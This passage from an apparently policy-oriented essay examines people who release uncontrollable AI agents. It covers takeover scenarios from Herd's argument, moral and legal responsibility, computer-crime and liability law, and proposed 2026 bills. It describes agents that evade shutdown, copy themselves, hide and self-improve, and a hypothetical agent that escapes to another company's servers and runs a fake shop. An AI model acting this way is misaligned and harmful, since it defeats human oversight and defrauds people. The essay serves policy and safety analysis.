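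The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. These forecasts are consistent with fairly good defences, but they don't show why the experts thought the risk was low. If the 5% is right, deliberate launches can add at most 5 percentage points to the risk under rapid progress. One point would still be a 1% chance of more than 800 million deaths, so launches would be worth preventing even if they added little to the risk.

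### If alignment works

Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that preventing accidents could still leave another danger. He expects the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, to follow its owner's orders. He thinks an obedient AGI is probably easier to build than one that cares about everyone, and that the people in charge will prefer it because they like power and their own values.

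The first owners could use their AGI to stop anyone else from building one, a step alignment researchers call a pivotal act. Herd doubts they will. If AI improves fairly slowly, they would have to rely on methods such as hacking rival projects to sabotage them and then monitoring everybody, which could fail or start a nuclear war. They may also lack the nerve. If they don't stop others, more and more people would own an AGI that can make itself smarter, until someone tells theirs to hide, improve itself and take over. That AGI could build up its strength in hidden factories, and underground or in space if necessary.

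Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each owner is safer attacking first than waiting to be attacked, though everyone would be better off if nobody attacked. The number of owners keeps growing, which makes an attack more likely. In the terms of Bengio's poll, Herd expects a low P_C, a P_B that rises as AGI spreads, and a low P_D because surprise attacks are hard to stop.

Herd's argument is mostly about people who, like Russell's Dr. Evil, want to win and keep control of their AI. They would be misusing an obedient system, so most wouldn't be deliberate launchers as defined here. But the same spread of AGI would also give hostile launchers what they need, and an owner who told an AGI to hide and improve itself would risk losing control of it. One commenter adds that people can easily turn an open-source model that cares about everyone into one that only follows orders.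 If so, making the first AGIs benevolent wouldn't be enough.

The most serious objection in the comments is that two of Herd's premises conflict. If whoever attacks first can defeat everyone else, the first owners of an AGI could have stopped its spread. If they couldn't, a later attacker probably couldn't win either. Herd replies that an act can be difficult and still succeed, and that responsible owners might keep putting off such a bloody attack until the worst person carried it out. With this reply, his argument still holds for an attacker who wants to rule. The objection matters less for a hostile launcher, who only needs to cause enough destruction before losing.

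Another commenter doubts that attackers have such an advantage outside biotechnology. That is a good objection to Herd's scenario, in which the first attack almost always wins, but biotechnology might be all a hostile launcher needs. A third points out that superhuman AIs would advise their owners, and would presumably warn them if a winner-takes-all contest was likely to end in disaster. The warning could restrain owners who want to survive, but not those who want the disaster.

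Nuclear deterrence is the nearest precedent for such a standoff, and Herd notes that it has lasted so far with only nine participants. A commenter suggests that more participants might strengthen deterrence, since everyone else has a reason to unite against an aggressor. This could be true of governments, which have territory and can be identified, but deterrence is much less likely to work on an anonymous person who has already released an agent.

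Herd acknowledges good arguments that his scenario is not inevitable, and his argument depends on several uncertain forecasts about how AI will develop. The part of his argument about accidents needs fewer assumptions. As long as P_B and the chance of defences failing don't fall as fast as P_C, deliberate use of AI will make up a growing share of the danger, even if the total is falling. He thinks humanity might survive for a while with a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments. He hopes that the first people to talk to one will see the danger, agree to stop AGI from spreading, and share its benefits widely enough for others to accept the agreement.

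## Moral and legal responsibility of the launcher

If someone launches an agent and it robs or kills a stranger, the launcher may not have chosen the victim, known about the method or been able to intervene. People are normally to blame for an event only if they had some control over it. A launcher could therefore admit to starting the agent but deny responsibility for what it did afterwards.

### The responsibility gap

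When a machine does damage, we usually blame the operator for using it badly or the manufacturer for building it badly. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that neither may deserve the blame if the machine learns from experience. Its behaviour then depends partly on what happens after it leaves the factory, so the manufacturer can't predict what it will do, and the operator can't fully control it.

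Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it out didn't choose this target. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths.

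His conclusion weakens the case of a launcher who wants to use the gap in responsibility as an excuse. If nobody could answer for what the agent does, the launcher had a good reason not to release it.

A common reply to the gap is to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have been unable to brake in time, but we still blame them for the crash because they were sober when they decided to drink and drive. Unlike Matthias's operator, who never had full control of the learning machine, a deliberate launcher had control at least until the launch and gave it up knowingly.

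Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen the harm, as the philosopher Manuel Vargas pointed out in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). An agent's goals might drift for a year before it hurts anyone, and the harm might be of a kind nobody had thought of. But a launcher doesn't have to foresee the details to be responsible, just as someone who drops a brick from a bridge doesn't have to know who it will hit. If a person tells an unsupervised agent to make money, fraud is an obvious possibility, but a new disease would be very surprising unless the agent was far more capable than today's open-weight models.

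A small part of the responsibility gap may remain for unforeseeable harms. The part is small because one purpose of an off switch is to limit harms that nobody foresaw. A launcher who removes the switch can't predict which mistakes the agent will make, but knows that nobody will be able to correct them.

Launching an autonomous AI is more like releasing a dangerous animal than driving drunk. If someone lets a tiger loose in a town, the tiger chooses whom to attack, but people would still blame the person who opened the cage. In English law, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for the damage it does, whether or not the keeper was careless. A keeper who loses or abandons the animal remains its keeper until someone else takes over.

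The comparison has limits, because people know roughly what a tiger can do, and a tiger can't copy itself or fall into the hands of someone who makes it more dangerous. If a stranger takes a copy of a released agent and orders it to attack hospitals, much of the blame moves to the stranger. But the rule about abandoned animals seems right for agents too. A launcher who can no longer stop an agent can still warn people, hand over its passwords and files, and explain how it works, and refusing to help would be a further wrong.

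### Intention, recklessness and negligence

In legal terms, three people who each run an identical agent that destroys a hospital's records can be at fault in different ways. One who ordered it to attack hospitals acted intentionally. One who realised that it might do something of the kind and ran it anyway, without a good reason, acted recklessly. One who never thought about the danger, though a sensible person would have, acted negligently. Most people would blame the first most and the third least, and only the first two could be deliberate launchers.

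How reckless someone is depends on the size of the risk and on their reason for taking it. If a launch has a one in a thousand chance of killing a million people, the expected toll is a thousand deaths. A few thousand dollars of income could not justify that. A reckless launcher may therefore deserve more blame than someone who uses an agent to hurt one enemy, even though the launcher doesn't want to hurt anybody.

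It is also becoming harder for launchers to claim that they were merely negligent. In 2023 someone could honestly have thought that a self-running agent was a toy. Since the break-ins of 2026, anyone with the skill to set one up has probably heard that agents can attack real systems. Someone who deliberately avoids finding out is closer to being reckless than to being innocently ignorant.

Two people who launch the same agent for the same reason make equally bad choices, even if by luck one agent runs out of money within a week and the other ruins hundreds of families. Courts usually punish the second person more severely, partly because it's hard to prove how dangerous a launch was if it caused no harm.

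### Sincere belief and consent

A successionist, who believes AI should replace humans, may accept full responsibility for a launch but deny that it was wrong. A sincere successionist lacks the malice of a mass murderer, but that alone does not excuse them.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing. Gideon Rosen has argued that a person who sincerely thinks a wrong act is right deserves blame only if they are to blame for the mistake. Elizabeth Harman has argued that such a person can be blameworthy even if the mistake is not their fault. A successionist would struggle to escape blame even on Rosen's view, because they know that nearly everyone else objects to human extinction and so have strong reason to check their reasoning before they act.

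A more basic objection is that the people who would die have not consented. Even a surgeon who is certain an operation would help a patient may not perform it if the patient refuses. The successionist has a weaker case than the surgeon, because the people who would die are not supposed to benefit.

A launcher imposes a possibly fatal risk on billions of people without their consent and leaves them no means of changing it. Successionists could compare this to driving, which also imposes risks without consent, but drivers impose roughly similar risks on one another, and everyone can try to change the rules of the road. Successionists could also argue that the interests of future AIs outweigh ours. Because a launch risks other people's lives, even someone who accepts this would need to be confident, not merely hopeful, that the released agent had experiences, that its life would go well and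 that it would not prevent a better successor.

The argument is less clear when someone frees an AI they think is suffering, since the AI didn't consent to its treatment either. Its lack of consent could justify ending the mistreatment, but it doesn't justify removing every means of stopping the AI, because people can treat a being well and still be able to restrain it.

### What Morris had to intend

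In 1988, Robert Morris released a worm that he could not call back, and it disabled many computers. A jury convicted him under a 1986 federal law that applied to anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000.

Morris appealed, arguing that prosecutors also had to prove that he intended the loss. According to the federal appeals court's opinion, *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), he had aimed to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, but the judges upheld his conviction. They noted that the 1984 version of the law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while Congress in 1986 put "intentionally" before the access alone. Morris pointed out that members of Congress had described the offence as "malicious damage", but the judges found the law's wording and structure more persuasive.

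He also argued that he had only exceeded his authorisation, since he was entitled to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and to exchange mail with others on the network. The court rejected this as well, because he had exploited a hole in the mail program to enter other computers, rather than using it to send mail, and his worm guessed passwords for machines where he had no account.

The estimated cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

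The 1991 judgment against Morris weakens the defense of a launcher who claims not to have intended any damage. But Morris did mean his worm to enter other people's computers, and the decision does not settle the case of someone who launches an AI agent and leaves it to decide whether to break in anywhere.

### Computer crime today

Congress later divided the offence according to the person's state of mind. The main US computer-fraud law is now section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*. Britain's equivalent is the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (1990), which later laws have amended. The most relevant offences compare as follows:

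| Offence | State of mind about the act | State of mind about the damage | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmits a program or command | Intends damage | 10 years, or life if someone dies |
| US, 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intends unauthorised access | Reckless | 5 years |
| US, 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intends unauthorised access | None required | 1 year |
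| UK, section 3 | Knows the act is unauthorised | Intends to impair a computer, or is reckless | 10 years |
| UK, section 3ZA | Knows the act is unauthorised | Intends serious damage, or is reckless | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |

The 10-year and 5-year American terms apply only if the offense also causes further harm, such as a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, a physical injury or damage to ten or more computers. The life sentence applies only if the offender knowingly or recklessly caused a death, or tried to cause one. Today Morris would probably face a charge under (B) or (C).

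Section 3ZA suits a dangerous launch better than any of the American offences. It covers serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, including deaths and interruptions to supplies of food, water or power. Creating a significant risk of such damage is enough, so a court could convict someone whose attack failed. The UK government explained in its notes on the section that the existing maximum sentence of ten years was inadequate when an attack seriously damaged critical infrastructure.

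All five offences apply to a launcher who orders an agent to break into computers. The UK Parliament defined an "act" to include causing an act to be done, so a British defendant couldn't escape liability simply because the agent carried out the break-in.

These laws fit a reckless launch less well. In both countries recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the intrusion. American prosecutors using (B) or (C) have to show that the defendant intended unauthorised access, and British prosecutors that the defendant knew the act was unauthorised. Starting an agent on your own computer is not unauthorised, and if you thought it might break into someone else's but didn't order or expect it to, you were only reckless about the break-in. Prosecutors could argue that telling an agent to survive at all costs amounts to knowing that it will break in, but a jury might not agree.

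Other criminal laws could fill part of this gap. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, includes an offence of recklessly putting someone in danger of death or serious injury. The offence doesn't require computer access or an actual injury, but it wouldn't cover a launch that endangered only money or data.

### Claims for compensation

Victims can often seek compensation without proving intent by suing for negligence. They generally have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, and that the defendant's failure to take reasonable precautions caused an injury the law recognises. Launching an AI without an off switch would be good evidence of carelessness.

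The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it acted by itself. In effect, California has refused to recognise a responsibility gap in civil cases. The law came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The change is smaller than it sounds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written before the bill passed, found no case in which the defence had succeeded. Its one example of an attempt was Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the claim and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 to a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The committee stressed that victims must still prove every part of their case. Business groups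 feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved, but the final law expressly lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability or show that someone else was at fault.

Under strict liability, the victim need not prove carelessness. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land must pay for the damage if it escapes. American courts apply a related rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The rule generally covers uncommon activities that carry a high risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care.

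Whether this rule covers a launch would depend on how the court described the activity. The court could describe it as running an AI agent, which is now common and mostly harmless, or as running one that nobody can stop, which is uncommon and not obviously safe. The second description seems fairer, since the launcher chose to give up control. But the rule is designed for physical harm, so it would probably not help people who had only lost money.

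The European Union's new product liability directive has the same weakness. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Financial loss alone doesn't qualify. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which includes much of what a launcher would use.

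In the United States, victims of hacking can also sue whoever broke the computer-fraud law, Section 1030, usually within two years of discovering the damage. They would have to prove the same state of mind that a prosecutor would, but a civil court requires less convincing evidence.

### A student's agent

A hypothetical student in California downloads an open-weight model and a free agent program. He rents a server, tells the agent to earn money and avoid being switched off, and gives it sole control of its passwords and wallet. He expects it to earn the money by writing advertising copy. Two months later, it has moved to another company's servers and opened a fake online shop, where 600 people in Britain and Germany pay $200 each for heaters that don't exist.

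This is a reckless launch because the student knew he was giving up control. He is morally to blame for the fraud, since an unsupervised agent that has to earn money to cover its running costs might well cheat somebody, but he is less to blame than a person who ordered a fraud.

The student could be surprisingly hard to prosecute. Wire fraud in the United States requires intent to defraud, and he can say he intended honest work. If his messages show that he expected scams and didn't mind, the case against him is much stronger. Computer-crime laws don't clearly apply to the shop, because its customers sent their money willingly and nobody broke into their computers.

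Suppose the agent also takes over a British company's email account to make the shop look genuine. Although the student never left California, British courts have jurisdiction over section 3 offences if the computer concerned was in Britain. American law can also cover computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications. The main obstacle would be proving that he intended the intrusion or knew about it, unless prosecutors could persuade a court that his order to avoid being switched off was enough.

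His actions after learning of the fraud could matter more than the launch. If he spends the agent's earnings knowing they came from fraud, he risks a money laundering charge. If he reports the shop at once and tells investigators everything he knows, a prosecutor may be more likely to believe he meant no harm.

The customers' civil claims are also uncertain. The student used the AI, so AB 316 prevents him from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. However, courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness when a stranger has lost only money. The customers would do better to argue that the shop's false promises count as the student's own. The Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot similarly, but the airline had chosen to communicate through the chatbot, whereas the student didn't know the shop existed. The EU directive and strict liability for dangerous activities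 probably wouldn't help, because nobody suffered a physical injury and the student never supplied the agent to anyone as a product.

If the customers win and the student has $4,000, each of them gets less than $7.

### The publisher, the programmer and the host

The customers' lawyers would look for someone with more money. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) reports a discussion in Washington where Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, described the usual target: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." The speakers thought liability could be harder to establish when a user deliberately directs the wrongdoing or when several people have modified an open-source model. Both are likely in a deliberate launch.

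**The publisher of the weights** also can't blame the AI's autonomy under California law, but it can blame the student. It could argue that it released a general-purpose model with safeguards and that the student chose to remove control. The customers could answer that, with millions of downloads, it was foreseeable that someone would launch the model this way. This answer is stronger if the publisher's own tests showed that the model could copy itself or break into computers.

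Publishing model weights might be a crime in the UK. It is an offence there to supply an article, including electronic data, while believing that it is likely to be used for computer misuse, and the maximum sentence is two years. Almost any popular model will help some criminals, but it would be strange to treat every publisher as an offender for that reason. A court would probably want evidence that the publisher expected the particular model to be used mostly, or at least often, for crime.

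**The agent program's author** may be a volunteer with no more money than the student. The American computer-fraud statute bars civil claims under it for negligently designed software, but not claims under other laws. An author who wrote a general program for running agents has done little wrong, but one who added tools for evading shutdown and advertised them to criminals would be in a much worse position.

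**The host** is the easiest of these to identify, and is often the only one that can stop the agent. It usually has no duty to inspect everything its customers run. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for illegal content they don't know about, but they can lose this protection if they learn of it and don't act quickly. This rule seems suitable for agents, because a host that ignores repeated reports of a fraudulent shop has made a choice of its own, unlike one that unknowingly rented out a server.

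Companies can also shift losses by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a leading AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term may settle whether the provider or its customer pays, but it doesn't bind a stranger whom the agent has harmed, and it doesn't give a launcher such as a student the money to pay.

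### Launchers the law can't find, bill or frighten

Courts cannot act against a launcher nobody has identified. The man behind MJ Rathbun came forward voluntarily but remained anonymous, and investigators never learned who wrote Code Red or Slammer. A launcher who pays in cryptocurrency and lets the agent open its own accounts could be just as hard to trace.

Two bills in Congress would make tracing easier. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency develop ways for organisations to discover agents on their networks, verify who built them and cut them off. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* quotes one of its sponsors comparing this to a driving licence for every agent. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, in a draft described by CyberScoop, would make providers link each agent to the identity of its human operator. He introduced it on 21 July 2026, according to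 Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the same day OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. These measures could help websites refuse unidentified agents, but they would not make a launcher register an agent. An agent that hijacks other people's computers may also appear to belong to those computers' owners.

Even if investigators find the launcher, he may be unable to pay for the damage. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage, an expected harm of $100,000. A student with $4,000 and a 50% chance of staying anonymous would expect to pay only $200 (0.1 × 0.5 × $4,000). Raising the damages to $10 million would not change that amount.

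A related problem is that ordinary damages give developers too little reason to prevent the worst AI disasters, which would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, or would leave no courts to order payment. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for this risk in advance, through punitive damages when a similar failure causes less harm and the company can afford to compensate for it. He would allow these damages even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly.

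Let H be the expected amount, per release, of harm that nobody could ever pay for, and let q be the chance that the release causes a smaller accident that reaches court. In outline, the punitive damages for that accident should be H/q. If a release has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, H is $10 million. If q is 1%, the punitive damages come to $1 billion. A company facing that sum would have good reason to spend several million dollars to make the release safer.

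Courts would have trouble estimating H, as the wide disagreement among experts suggests. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation. In this example, if the smaller accident did $5 million of harm, Weil's method would set punitive damages at 200 times the compensation, so the method would probably need new legislation or a change in how judges apply that limit.

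Weil's approach would have little effect on the student, who can't pay a billion dollars either. It would help with deliberate launches by influencing companies that publish model weights. A company that might have to pay heavily for a small disaster would want to know in advance whether someone could use its model to cause a large one. But some companies would stop publishing useful models, including ones that safety researchers depend on.

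Compulsory insurance has a similar advantage. Keith reports that the Washington panel discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. An insurer would check its customers' precautions, and victims could get paid even if a company went bankrupt. But reactors are easy to find and need a licence. A similar scheme could cover AI developers and hosts, but a student with a downloaded model would not buy a policy.

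Prison can deter people who have no money, but not those who expect to die in the catastrophe. Some successionists might also be willing to go to prison for doing what they think is right. The law is more useful against these people before the launch. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to obtain a program or data intending to use it for computer misuse, so the police could act before any agent was running. They would need evidence of that intention, because almost everyone else who downloads the same program or data does so innocently.

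Harsh penalties can also deter launchers from reporting a runaway agent. Morris and a friend sent their instructions for killing the worm anonymously, and a reckless launcher who fears twenty years in prison may say nothing. Courts could offer a much lower sentence to launchers who quickly report the agent and help to remove it. This wouldn't sway a hostile launcher, but reckless ones are probably far more common, and their knowledge of the agent's accounts and files could save a lot of time.

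### Bills that would punish the launch itself

Most of these laws apply only after an agent has stolen, damaged or endangered something. Several American lawmakers proposed new offences in 2026, though none of the bills described here focuses on knowingly releasing an agent that nobody can stop.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, comes closest to covering the student. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that it would apply the computer-fraud law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Prosecutors might then no longer have to show that the operator intended the break-in, which would close much of the gap in the present law. Calling an agent reckless is odd, because recklessness normally means that a person was aware of a risk.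 Hawley had earlier described his aim more clearly, in remarks reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, as punishing users who knowingly deploy an agent and allow it to commit crimes.

The same bill would make developers liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards to an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. State and federal attorneys general could also ask a court to stop an operator or developer from attempting a hacking offence, which could prevent a launch if investigators discovered it in time. But the bill is about hacking, so it might not cover the student's fake shop.

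Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). It would also ban systems with dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution.

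The bill would make deploying some uncontrollable systems a crime even if they had not hurt anyone. But it defines the offence by what the AI can do, not by whether the person has kept a means of stopping it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. If so, the bill could criminalize people who closely supervise their systems. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

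*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a narrower ban on self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, that would last until federal safeguards exist. The ban might not cover the agents in the replication experiments, because an agent can copy itself without improving itself.

The AI Kill Switch Act would reach still fewer launchers. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require major developers to keep the ability to shut down their own models and to obey emergency government orders. It applies to systems that would cost more than $100 million to develop and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The bill would therefore not cover someone who released an agent as an experiment or to set it free, although such people are among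 the most likely to leave out a kill switch on purpose.

Another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would double the fines for several kinds of fraud and for money laundering when the offender uses AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The higher fines might deter a professional fraudster, but they wouldn't help prosecutors prove that a reckless launcher intended fraud.

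An offence aimed at deliberate launches could borrow from section 3ZA, which punishes people for creating a significant risk of serious damage. The offence could apply to anyone who releases an agent knowing that there may be no reliable way to stop it and reckless about whether it will do serious harm. It would not need to mention hacking or the launcher's ultimate purpose.

The main difficulty would be deciding which agents are dangerous enough for the law to cover. A law that covered every unattended program would catch hobbyists whose agents could do little more than post on a website, while one that covered only superintelligence would apply too late in the student's case. An agent's ability to copy itself to other people's computers without permission might be a workable threshold, because researchers can test for it and few ordinary users need it. An agent without this ability could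 still defraud people from rented servers, so the law would need a second test based on the harm an agent could do.
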